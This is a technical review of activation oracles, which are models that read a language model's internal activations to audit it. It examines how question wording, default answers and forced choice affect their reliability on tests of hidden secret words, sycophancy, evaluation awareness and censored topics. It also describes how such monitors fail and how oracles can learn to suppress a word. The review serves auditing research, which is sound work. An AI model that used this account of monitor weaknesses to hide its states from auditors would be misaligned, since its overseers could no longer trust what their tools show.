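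These counts make it unlikely that the oracle was only matching words. They don't rule out the other kind of text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the situation and answers from that. The 25-token window usually leaves out the user's question, which the target model can draw on at every later token. The window also includes words after the segment, which can't have influenced the activations because the model attends only backwards. Jo's conclusion that the readings "cannot be reduced to text recovery" therefore holds for the words near the activation but not for the user's question.

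### Whether the closed question is a paraphrase

Someone who had read one of the replies would answer all three questions with the same word, but only the closed question reveals that the answer is a way of getting somewhere and names the two options. A correct answer to "What is the model recommending?" has to pick out walking from everything a model might recommend, while the closed question needs at most one bit from the activations, enough to choose between two words already in the prompt. The rise from 2 to 11 is therefore not a pure measure of paraphrase robustness.

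The two open questions are closer to paraphrases of each other, since neither names an answer, but they differ in tense. "Going to give" fits badly at the control, where the model has already begun its recommendation. Tense can't be the whole explanation, because the closed question also says "going to". A question such as "Which way of getting there is the model recommending?" would help separate the remaining causes, because it reveals the topic without naming either option. Rephrasing the closed question in several ways, with the same two options, would also help.

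Jo conjectures that choosing between two answers is close to the oracle's training data, while predicting an answer to an open question is outside it. The training data that Karvonen and colleagues describe only partly support this. The printed examples of two-answer questions are all yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this article about Sports?", and none offers a choice like "walk or drive". The open questions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", mostly concern the assistant's instructions and manner. The oracle was also trained to predict nearby tokens, which is very similar to the task it failed but uses a different request.

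One could test the conjecture directly by asking the oracle, just before the recommendation, to predict the next ten tokens, in the wording used about 300,000 times in its training. That request is open but familiar. If it recovered "walk" about as often as the closed question does, familiarity would be the better explanation for the closed question's success. If it failed, the narrow choice of answers would be the better explanation.

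Familiarity with a question's form certainly affects how well ordinary models answer it. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. The models answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy, but got only about 55% on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. The open questions matched the training data more closely. Closed questions are therefore not necessarily easier when the model has learned the facts in another form.

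The evidence mostly favors giving oracles options. Torrielli and colleagues found that scoring a list of candidate words was more accurate than free text on all four oracles they tested. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports some success with multiple-choice questions about why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. When the oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems in free text, it produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. But options don't always help. In an earlier account of that work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle did hardly better than chance (AUC 0.55) at predicting whether the target model would answer A or B.

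### A control for each wording

Jo concludes that a negative reading can't be interpreted without a positive control for the exact wording used. Showing that the oracle works, even on this kind of activation, isn't enough, because it did here and the first question still failed.

When the question is open, the oracle's failure to give an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks the activations are equally likely to contain a recommendation to walk or not, and the oracle fails to answer "walk". With the open question, the oracle misses the recommendation in 14 of the 16 cases where it is present. Even if it never says "walk" when the recommendation is absent, the failure lowers the probability that the recommendation is present only from 50% to 47%. With the closed question, the oracle misses 5 of 16, and on unrelated text it avoids "walk" in 19 of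 23 readings. A failure then lowers the probability to about 27%, which is useful evidence but still far from showing that the recommendation is absent.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that probes could detect a secret word inside oracles that failed to name it. They trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word, and expected each oracle to become especially good at reading its own model's word. In the clearest setting, an oracle trained only on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

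Their result means that a control should match the answer as well as the wording. An oracle that can't name "leaf" may correctly name "moon" in reply to the same question, so it could pass a control that uses "moon" and its failure on "leaf" would still be uninformative. In the car-wash study, the oracle answered "walk" for 11 of the 16 replies that recommended walking. For a usable reading, it would likewise have to answer "drive" for the replies that recommended driving, and do so more often than it answers "drive" for a recipe.

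## Yes-or-no questions and the order of the options

An oracle that gives the same answer to almost every question may be able to read activations but have a strong default answer. The oracle in the car-wash study usually answered "drive" when it had nothing relevant to read, and Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. A written answer shows only which option was more probable. The probability of "Yes" can rise whenever yes is correct, but the written answer will still be "No" if that probability never exceeds the probability of "No".

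Bauer and colleagues found this pattern in a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user against the answer it would otherwise give. The original oracle from Karvonen and colleagues received activations from a target model's written reasoning and had to detect whether the reply was sycophantic. Its accuracy was 0.50, the same as always answering "No" if half the replies were sycophantic. Bauer and colleagues then scored each reply by the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", where logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. This score had an AUC of 0.83.

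### A good ranking behind identical answers

As before, the AUC is the chance that a reply with the property, here sycophancy, scores higher than one without it, with a tie counting as half. AUC stands for the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of sycophantic replies that score above each possible cutoff against the share of other replies that do. An AUC of 0 means that every sycophantic reply scored lower than every non-sycophantic one.

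The table shows scores for six invented replies, three of them sycophantic, under two wordings of the question. Each score is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", and the oracle answers "Yes" only when the score is positive. The second wording raises every score by 1.2.

| Reply | Sycophantic | Score, first wording | Answer | Score, second wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | −0.5 | No | 0.7 | Yes |
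| B | Yes | −1.0 | No | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | Yes | −2.0 | No | −0.8 | No |
| D | No | −1.5 | No | −0.3 | No |
| E | No | −2.5 | No | −1.3 | No |
| F | No | −3.0 | No | −1.8 | No |

With the first wording, every answer is "No" and the accuracy is 3/6, or 0.50. But the sycophantic reply has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs (all but C against D), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the second wording, the accuracy rises to 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC stays at 0.89 because the ranking of the replies by score hasn't changed.

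Real questions behave similarly. In a forum post, Bauer and colleagues report that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can easily change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the AUC stays relatively stable. Some of that change may be legitimate, because "somewhat" lowers the threshold for a yes.

An oracle with a stable AUC can still change its answers when a question is paraphrased. In the example, replies A and B still get "No" with one wording and "Yes" with the other. An auditor with a single reply can't rank it against others and needs a cutoff. Setting one requires labeled examples, and it may not suit new material. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tuned sycophancy detectors on moral dilemmas and tested them on judgments about sarcasm. Performance dropped drastically. Because the AUC held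 up better, they attribute much of the drop to cutoffs that no longer fit.

Language models that read ordinary text also have strong default answers. Ivanova and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a model's reasoning was about to end, and it answered yes at least 97% of the time, although the true rate was 50%. Versions that gave a score from 0 to 100 also leaned toward yes but ranked the cases slightly better than chance, with an AUC of up to 0.62.

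An oracle can also rank its answers well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Torrielli and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between an oracle's confidence and how often it is right. When they derived confidence from the log-probability of the answer, the Qwen3-8B oracle had an AUC of 0.84 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones and a calibration error of 0.255. The Gemma-2-9B oracle had a much lower AUC (0.67) but a calibration error of only 0.04.

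AUC also removes a default toward one answer only if the default shifts all the scores equally. That is plausible when every item gets the same question, but less so when the questions differ. According to *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, the released Qwen3-8B oracle correctly answered 60% of yes-or-no questions about invented people without receiving any activations. Either it picked up hints from the questions or its default matched the more common answer. Hints in the questions would raise AUC as well as accuracy.

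### Two sycophancy tests compared

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reported that an oracle could barely detect sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the default "No". Their paper calls the result largely a calibration artifact, while their forum post more cautiously calls the default part of the problem. But the earlier paper already reported AUC, which a fixed default can't lower.

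The test used Scruples, a collection of moral dilemmas from Reddit, which Qwen3-32B had to judge by answering A or B. The experimenters found about 200 prompts where a hint about the user's own view reliably flipped the answer, and built a set of ten prompts with the hint and ten without. The model consistently answered A without the hint. With it, the model consistently answered B and defended that answer in its reasoning without mentioning the user's preference. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.60, and it showed little signal at most other positions. The post's summary gives about 0.55 for this test, but the main text reports that figure for predicting whether the model would answer A or B. The later workshop paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, still reports that the oracle performs at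 or near chance.

Both tests draw on Scruples, but they differ in several other ways.

| | Earlier test | Test by Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B | Probably Qwen3-8B, as in their other experiments |
| Activations | Whole reply, for the score of 0.60 | Written reasoning |
| Typical question | "Is this answer influenced by the user?" | "Is this response sycophantic?" |
| Replies | 10 with the hint, 10 without | Number not in the text |
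| AUC | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Twenty replies are too few to establish that the two results differ. With one score per reply, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85 and includes 0.83. The oracle had the whole reply, so too few activations can't explain the lower score. No one has varied the model and the question separately, so each could account for part of the gap.

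The default could be the explanation if the experimenters computed the AUC from written answers instead of logits, but the post doesn't describe the scoring. An AUC computed from yes-or-no answers is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so an oracle that always answers "No" gets exactly 0.5. With ten replies in each group, the AUC must be a multiple of 0.05. Both 0.60 and 0.55 fit, but rounding could also produce these figures. It is also unclear whether the larger oracle had the same default. When the question was whether the model was missing any information, this oracle reported missing information 59% of the time even though nothing was missing.

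The higher score needs checking too, because text inversion could produce it. Ivanova and colleagues built a larger sycophancy set from Scruples and gave GPT-5.2 only the text of the reasoning and a few labeled examples. It did as well as linear probes on the activations (0.825 against 0.809, on a measure where chance is 0.25). They also had the target model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and measured how evenly its probabilities were spread over the possible answers. This measure of uncertainty alone detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.83, because the model tended to be less sure of its answer in the sycophantic cases. If the replies that Bauer and colleagues used share these features, their oracle could have reached 0.83 by reconstructing the reasoning or by detecting uncertainty.

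The earlier test has a different confound. Every reply with the hint ended in B and every reply without it ended in A, so an oracle could have separated the groups by reading the answer alone. This should have made the test easier, but the oracle still did poorly. Scoring the 32B oracle by its logits on all 200 or so prompts, with the questions from both tests, would show how much of the gap comes from calibration.

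### Evaluation or deployment

A question that names two options avoids the default "No", but the order of the options can then influence the answer. Donnelly and colleagues allowed for this in their evaluation-awareness study by asking the question with "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, each with and without an instruction to answer with one of the two words. They subtracted the logit for "deployment" from the logit for "evaluation", and used the score from each order separately as well as the average of both. They did this with activations from three depths of the model, which gave 18 ways to score a reply (3 depths × 2 instruction settings × 3 order scores).

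Suppose a is the effect of the activations on the score, w is a general preference for the word "evaluation", and p is the advantage an option gets from coming first. The scores are then

evaluation first: a + w + p

deployment first: a + w − p

average: a + w

Averaging removes the position effect p and leaves w. Neither effect changes the AUC if it is the same for every reply, so averaging helps the AUC only when p varies between replies, for example if position matters more when the activations are less clear. Averaging matters more for written answers, where even a constant p can decide which word the oracle writes.

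The best of the 18 scores was a single result, not an average, and came from the version with deployment first and the instruction included, using activations from three quarters of the way through the model. The best position was the last token before the model's reasoning. The results behind the median AUC of 0.632 differed widely across the four benchmarks, and are shown here next to those of the same model with its oracle adapter switched off.

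| Benchmark | Contents | Oracle | Adapter off | Adapter off, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Reasoning problems | 0.716 | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| EvalAwareBench | Harmful requests with cues that suggest a test | 0.702 | 0.294 | 0.706 |
| WildChat | Real conversations with a chatbot | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.569 |
| Triggers | Harmful agent tasks that hint at a test | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.488 |

The last column gives the AUC if a lower score counts as "evaluation", which is 1 minus the column before it. Its median is about 0.64, as high as the oracle's, so the model without oracle training separated the replies about as well as the oracle did, but in the wrong direction. It would not have been a usable detector, because no one could have known to reverse its scores without the labels. The comparison suggests that oracle training mostly corrected the direction of the answer and did little to extract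 more information from the activations.

The oracle's own direction was also unstable. At the start of the reasoning, its AUC fell from 0.702 to 0.332 on EvalAwareBench but rose from 0.716 to 0.825 on BBH. The largest reversal was at the first token of the BBH prompts, where the AUC was 0.967 with no added system prompt and 0.103 with a system prompt that identified the model as one of the fictional models that mark suspected tests with a section sign.

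An activation at the first token can't contain information about the rest of the problem, because the model attends only backwards. But the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. The oracle's score evidently depended on the word, and the system prompt determined the direction. Swapping the options and averaging doesn't remove this effect, because the cue reaches the oracle through the activations and is therefore part of a, which averaging doesn't change.

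Changing the order of the options does not help if they are not opposites. A system prompt that described the interaction as deployment barely changed how often the model used the section sign on BBH (61.0%, against 63.2% without the description), but a prompt that described it as not an evaluation reduced the rate to 0.9%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can treat an interaction as both deployment and evaluation, in which case their oracle question has no single right answer in either order. Asking "Does the model believe this is an evaluation?" would avoid the problem, and a constant bias toward "No" would not matter if the experimenter ranked the replies by their logits.

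## When the oracle answers with words from its own question

When a question names two options, an oracle with no information about the answer picks one of them. An open question lets it answer with any word, including one from the question itself. Torrielli and colleagues recorded thousands of wrong answers to open questions in the secret-word game, and hardly any were wrong guesses at the secret. Most were generic words such as "secret", which appears in the question. In many of these cases, the oracles still gave the right word a higher probability than any other possible secret.

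### Twenty secrets and 6,000 readings

The game has 20 short, common secret words, such as "moon", "salt", "dance" and "rock", each with its own target model. For each word, Torrielli and colleagues combined 100 target prompts with three wordings of the oracle question, so each oracle gave 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 readings. Karvonen and colleagues released two of the four oracles, for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Other developers followed the same recipe to make the Gemma-3-27B oracle, and Torrielli and colleagues trained the one for Qwen3.6-27B.

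The target prompts never contain the secret word, and the questions are the same for all 20 words, so an oracle can't find the secret by reconstructing the target prompt or copying from its question. Without activations, its input would be identical for all 20 secrets. For each of the 300 combinations of target prompt and question, it would give the same answer 20 times and be right at most once. It could therefore be right in at most 300 of the 6,000 readings, or 5%.

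When the oracle answered in free text, always writing its most probable next token, its accuracy was 0.414 for Qwen3-8B, 0.234 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.217 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.433 for Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma-2-9B figure is close to the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues measured with the same oracle, although they used a different layer and the whole target prompt. The best earlier method that uses the model's internals had reached 4%.

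Accuracy varied widely between words, which the averages don't show. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers and took the most common one, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". The Gemma-3-27B oracle was right 59% of the time for "rock", so a word's difficulty depends partly on the oracle. The Gemma-2-9B oracle got "song" and "wave" wrong in all 300 readings of each word.

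### Wrong answers that are not guesses

On the Qwen3-8B oracle, 98% of the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words. On the other three, the figure rounds to 100%. So the oracles almost never mistook one secret for another. When the Qwen3-8B oracle named any of the 20 words, it was right about 97% of the time, since 41.4% of its readings named the right word and only about 1.2% named a wrong one. (Torrielli and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from theirs.)

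The paper's examples are "secret", "password", "yes" and an empty answer, which probably have different causes. One of the three oracle questions is "What is the secret word in this text?", so "secret" looks like question copying. Torrielli and colleagues trace "password" to target prompts that contain it, which would make it text inversion. "Yes" doesn't answer a "what" question, so it may be a habit from training, where yes-or-no questions were common. Empty answers make up 14% of the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's output. If that rate holds for the free-text readings, about 18% of its wrong answers are empty, and copying of any kind can explain at most the other 82%.

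Torrielli and colleagues say the oracles often take the wrong word from the question. They classify a wrong answer as copied from the question if its word appears in the question, and as copied from the target prompt if the word appears only in that prompt.

This rule can overstate question copying. When an output contains none of the 20 secrets, the scoring takes its first word as the answer. An output that begins "The password is" would be scored as "the", which is also in the question, so it would count as copying unless the scoring skips such words. Some target prompts may also share words with the question. One that Karvonen and colleagues used for the game ends with "What is the word?" If an oracle reconstructed this prompt and answered "word", the rule would count text inversion as question copying.

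The rule can make the opposite error with "password". It attributes the word to the target prompt whenever the prompt contains it, but the question alone could suggest "password", since a password is a secret word. One could check this by comparing how often the oracle answers "password" when the target prompt contains the word and when it doesn't.

An oracle can repeat words from the question and still be right. Karvonen and colleagues also tested target models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, and asked the oracle, "What does the extra hidden instruction say exactly, word for word?" The oracle tended to reply in full sentences, so they had GPT-4.1 extract the instruction from each reply. A correct reply can start with "The extra hidden instruction is", which repeats much of the question. For another task, they asked the oracle, "Answer with 'Male' or 'Female' only. What gender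 is most likely being referred to?" Every acceptable answer is a word from the question, and the oracle was right at least 97% of the time. Word overlap suggests copying in the secret-word game only because the question contains none of the secrets.

There is direct evidence that trained oracles copy words from the question, but not that they copy the placeholders. An oracle could in principle describe its row of question marks, as the untrained model did when it called its document empty, but none of the wrong answers that Torrielli and colleagues quote mentions question marks or a missing text.

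### How a generic word beats the right one

Torrielli and colleagues attribute these errors to surface form competition, a term that Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2021. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among everything it could write next, so a generic word can get more probability than the right answer even when the activations make the right answer clearly more likely than the other possible secrets.

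The table below gives invented probabilities for the first word of an oracle's answer when the activations carry information about "moon" and when they carry nothing useful.

| First word of the answer | Activations point to "moon" | Activations carry nothing useful |
|---|---|---|
| secret | 0.30 | 0.500 |
| password | 0.15 | 0.250 |
| yes | 0.10 | 0.150 |
| moon | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| leaf | 0.03 | 0.004 |
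| The other 18 secrets together | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Anything else | 0.15 | 0.080 |

An oracle that writes its most probable word answers "secret" in both cases, even though the probability of "moon" is more than 27 times as high in one as in the other. The written answer hides this difference, just as a default "No" can hide a good ranking of yes-or-no answers.

Holtzman and colleagues mainly studied different ways of writing the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", which split its probability between them. That could also happen in the secret-word game, where an oracle that wrote "lunar" would have read something real from the activations but would get no credit. More lenient scoring would fix this. The word "secret" is a different kind of competitor because it isn't another way of writing "moon", so no scoring rule could accept it.

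These experiments don't explain why the question's words have such high probabilities. One plausible reason is that language models often repeat words from their prompt, and injection changes the vectors at the placeholders but not those at the question's words.

### Forced choice

An auditor who can list the possible answers can exclude the generic words. In forced choice, Torrielli and colleagues put each of the 20 secrets in the answer position and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens. They then rescaled the 20 probabilities to sum to 1 and took the highest as the answer. In the invented case where the activations point to "moon", the 20 secrets have a total probability of 0.30, so "moon" gets 0.22 / 0.30, or 73%.

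In forced choice, the oracle receives the same open question as before, and only the way of reading its output changes. The list of candidate words isn't in the prompt, so the oracle can't copy from it. The closed question in the car-wash study, by contrast, put "walk" and "drive" in the prompt.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 0.414 | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.433 |
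| Accuracy with forced choice | 0.646 | 0.533 | 0.590 | 0.550 |
| Wrong free-text answers that name none of the 20 words | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those for which forced choice finds the secret | 40% | 39% | 48% | 32% |

Accuracy more than doubled for the two oracles that did worst in free text. Guessing explains little of this gain. If the Qwen3-8B oracle guessed at random among the 20 words whenever it failed to read the right one, its score of 0.646 would imply that it read the word in about 63% of the readings.

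The last row of the table is the best evidence that the activations often contained the information when the written answer missed it. The Gemma-3-27B oracle, which has the lowest recovery rate, gave about 3,400 wrong answers that named no secret, and forced choice found the right word for about 1,090 of them. An oracle that didn't use the activations could be right in at most 300 of all 6,000 readings, so at least 790 of these recoveries must depend on the activations. The other three oracles have more such recoveries. An auditor who got the answer "secret" and concluded that the activations did not contain the word would have been wrong in at least a third to a half of these cases.

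Forced choice also found the word in 23% to 30% of the readings where none of 20 sampled answers named it. This can happen because a word with a probability of 0.03 has a 54% chance of not appearing in 20 samples, but still wins a forced choice if every other candidate has a lower probability.

Where forced choice also failed, the word may not have been readable at the chosen layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, for example, the oracle could read the secret only from about layer 37 to layer 58 of 64. Or the word may have been readable but ranked below another candidate, perhaps because the oracle favors some words regardless of the activations.

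Forced choice recovers some answers that an oracle missed in free text, but it can also lose answers that the oracle got right. On the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, adding the recovered words to the free-text accuracy gives the full forced-choice accuracy: 0.234 + 0.39 × 0.766 = 0.533. On the Gemma-3-27B oracle, the same sum gives 0.61, but the measured accuracy was 0.550, so forced choice must have lost about 15% of the answers that this oracle got right in free text. Torrielli and colleagues don't discuss this loss. One possible cause is that forced choice appears to score each word as the start of the answer, while in free text an oracle may reach the secret only after a few introductory words.

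The greater limitation is that the right word was always on the list. If it were missing, forced choice would still return one of the candidates, and rescaling could make a very weak preference look strong. In the invented case where the activations carry nothing useful, the 20 secrets have a total probability of only 0.02, but "moon" still gets 0.008 / 0.02, or 40%. An auditor should therefore check both the candidates' total probability before rescaling and the winner's share. A very low total can mean that the activations contain no readable answer or that the list lacks the right one, although generic words can also lower it.

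Forced choice may not help when an oracle has learned to avoid the answer. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on models with a secret word ranked that word lower in their output than an ordinary oracle did. The difference was small in the early layers and grew sharply near the end, and removing the fine-tuned weights from the middle layers partly restored the word. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model suppressed only "leaf". Such an oracle gives the right word itself a lower probability, so the word may rank below the other candidates as well as below generic words. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test forced choice, but their measurements of rank suggest it would recover less in this setting.

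### Which answers to reject

An auditor looking for an unknown secret usually has no list. What remains is to decide which free-text answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence:

- **Answer probability.** The probability that the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer.
- **Agreement.** The share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one.
- **Written number.** The oracle's reply to a follow-up question, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?"
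- **Scored label.** The probability of "very high" among five fixed replies that run from "very low" to "very high".

The table shows the AUC of each measure, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. It includes forced choice for comparison, with the rescaled probability of the winning word as its confidence.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
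|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Written number | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Scored label | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.813 |
| Forced choice | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

The written number doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. In two readings of a model that was hiding "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote 100 after both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

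Torrielli and colleagues attribute the high numbers to chat models' tendency to express confidence whether or not they are right. Scoring the five labels recovers some signal. "Very high" was the most probable label in nearly every reading, but it was more probable after right answers than after wrong ones, a difference that a written reply can't show.

Answer probability and agreement rank the answers about equally well, but answer probability needs one generation instead of 20. They differ more in whether an auditor can read their values directly as the chance that an answer is correct. Agreement was much better calibrated than answer probability on the Qwen3-8B oracle, with a calibration error of 0.057, but much worse on the Gemma-2-9B oracle, with an error of 0.177.

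How well agreement is calibrated also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary. The figures above are for the usual temperature of 1. At 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle had a calibration error of 0.61, because it kept repeating the same answers and was right only about a fifth of the time. At 1.75, the answers varied more and the error fell to 0.04, although accuracy hardly changed (0.218 against 0.202). Torrielli and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few secret words that the auditor already knows. Five words were enough to get close to the best result.

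One test of whether these measures catch copying compared the right answers with only the copied ones. Both answer probability and agreement usually gave the copied answers lower confidence. But most of these errors were easy to spot without a confidence measure, because an auditor can reject any answer that merely repeats the question, such as "secret" for the secret word. The errors that matter most in an audit are plausible but wrong words. On the Qwen3-8B oracle, only about 70 of some 3,500 wrong answers named another of the 20 secrets. Some of the other wrong answers may also be plausible, but the AUC doesn't show how well any measure would reject those alone.

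Other tests have produced errors that are harder to catch. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific.

The paper by Torrielli and colleagues pools the three question wordings and doesn't report accuracy for each, so it can't show how much the wording affected the answers. One of their checks suggests that the ranking of the methods holds for each wording. They redrew the secret words, target prompts and questions at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed. The chance of drawing the same particular wording all three times is 1 in 27, so about 37 of the 1,000 sets should contain only that wording. Forced choice had a higher AUC than agreement in every set on every oracle, including any with a single wording. But a wording could lower the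 accuracy of both methods without changing which one does better.

### Agreement under a single wording

Bauer and colleagues sample ten answers and keep the result only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word game, accuracy was 46.6% without this filter. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 items, it would keep 194, of which about 183 would be right and 11 wrong. It would also discard most of the roughly 466 answers that were right without it. That may be acceptable for an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but a discarded answer is not evidence that the secret is absent.

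Agreement can also reject the right word when most samples copy. In the study by Torrielli and colleagues, the secret appeared at least once among the 20 samples but failed to become the chosen answer in 11% to 22% of all readings, depending on the oracle. (These shares come from combining two of their results.)

The filter works well against errors that vary from sample to sample. Suppose an oracle copies "secret" with a fixed probability each time. The chance that at least eight of ten samples agree on "secret" is then:

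| Probability of "secret" in one sample | Chance of passing the filter |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 93% |

An error that the oracle repeats nearly every time therefore passes a check for agreement nearly every time. All ten samples use the same activations and the same question, so their agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to give that answer to those inputs, not how likely the answer is to be right. Taking 1,000 samples instead of ten would only make that estimate more precise. If the question's wording is what makes "secret" so likely, it has the same effect on every sample and can't cause them to disagree.

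Suppose the oracle answers "secret" with probability 0.9 when asked "What is the secret word in this text?" and "moon", the correct word, with probability 0.7 when asked "Which noun do these hints describe?" If each question is sampled ten times, a filter that requires at least eight matching answers would usually keep "secret", a useless answer copied from the question. It would keep "moon" only 38% of the time, even though "moon" would usually be the majority answer.

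Varying the activations may not help either if the question stays the same, as the failed majority vote in the car-wash study showed.

Varying the injection strength also leaves the question unchanged. Torrielli and colleagues tried five strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the usual level, and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. The score's AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 on three oracles but was at chance (0.495) on Gemma-2-9B, where wrong answers were as stable as right ones. A word copied from the question may well stay the same when the injection strength changes slightly, so a stable answer may have nothing to do with the activations.

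Oracles can also be confidently wrong for reasons other than wording. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles were usually confident when they failed to name the secret they had learned to suppress, and they conclude that an oracle's uncertainty can't be relied on as a warning. Rewording the question might not fix such errors. For errors caused by wording, the 6,000 readings by Torrielli and colleagues include three questions for each of 2,000 pairs of secret word and target prompt, so their data could be used to measure how often the answer changes with the question.

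## Swapping or removing the activations

The tests so far changed only the question. The reverse test keeps the question word for word and changes the activations injected into the placeholders, or injects none. If the right answer has changed and the oracle's answer hasn't, the oracle's answer didn't come from the activations.

With the invented model that learned that Japan's currency is the krone, a user could ask the usual question, which includes "for example the dollar", and then repeat it with an activation from "She flew home to Mexico". An oracle that copies from its question would answer "the dollar" both times. If the answer changes from "the yen" to "the peso", the swapped activation must have caused the change, because nothing else was different. But the oracle may have recovered only the name of each country and supplied the currency itself.

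### Why text inversion passes a simple swap

An oracle that relies on text inversion reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers only from that reconstruction. It still uses the activation, and its answer may well be right, so neither a changed answer nor a high score reveals text inversion. But an auditor could have learned everything in the answer by giving the text to an ordinary language model.

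Activation oracles get a lot of practice at recovering nearby text, since most of their training examples ask them to predict tokens near the activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes an oracle that reports that the target model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, when the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before the activation. The oracle may have read the model's uncertainty from the activation, or it may have recovered only the words and guessed that the model was uncertain.

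No single control separates all the possible sources of an answer. The main ones in use are these:

| Control | Source it isolates | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Inject nothing | The oracle's prompt and its own knowledge | The answers are as good as before |
| Give an ordinary model the text instead of the activations | The text of the target prompt | The ordinary model does as well as the oracle |
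| Keep the tokens at the injected positions, change the text before them | The injected tokens themselves | The answer stays the same |
| Teach the target model facts that contradict common knowledge | The oracle's own knowledge | The answer is the common one |
| Keep all the text, change the target model | What the target model adds to the text | The answer changes to match the model |

### Injecting nothing

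Qwen models have information about topics that the Chinese government censors, but often refuse to discuss them or lie about them. Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle would reveal what the target model withheld. They used prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang, and scored three readings for each. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of the 9 readings with activations and in 7 without them. An ordinary Qwen model that received the conversation as text detected it in 5.

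The test shows that the oracle didn't need the activations. It doesn't show that they do harm, because a difference of two readings out of nine could easily be chance. The oracle started out as a Qwen model and has the same information about Tiananmen Square as its target. Without activations, it could have learned the topic only from its question, and the sample question that Jakkli and colleagues print, about whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting, states the topic. They suspect that oracle training also weakened the oracle's own censorship, which would explain why it answered so readily.

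A drawback of injecting nothing as a control is that it leaves the oracle with a row of bare question marks, which never occurred in its training, so it may behave differently than it would with uninformative activations. Injecting activations from unrelated text, like the recipes and code in the car-wash study, keeps the input in the form used in training. Both controls take little compute, and the workshop paper *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

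The arithmetic test in which the oracle kept producing the same few numbers is also a series of swaps, because each problem produces different activations. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B problems to answer without written reasoning and had the oracle predict each answer before the model wrote it. In the four published examples, the true answers are −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the oracle gave 10 all four times. When asked what answer the model was planning, the oracle gave 12 for two problems and 123456789 for another. In these examples, rewording the question changed the guess more reliably than changing the problem did.

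For the long problems, the target model may not have worked out the answer before it started writing, leaving no answer to read. That can't explain the result for 1 + 1, where the oracle made up the same numbers. Jakkli and colleagues add, but didn't check, that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, as the secret words often did below the word "secret".

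### Giving a model the text instead

Li and colleagues ran a text-only control on their six fact tasks. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the text fragment followed by the reader's prompt, without any activations. On Llama, this copy had the same average score as the trained reader.

| Task | Trained reader | Ordinary model, original text | Ordinary model, reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
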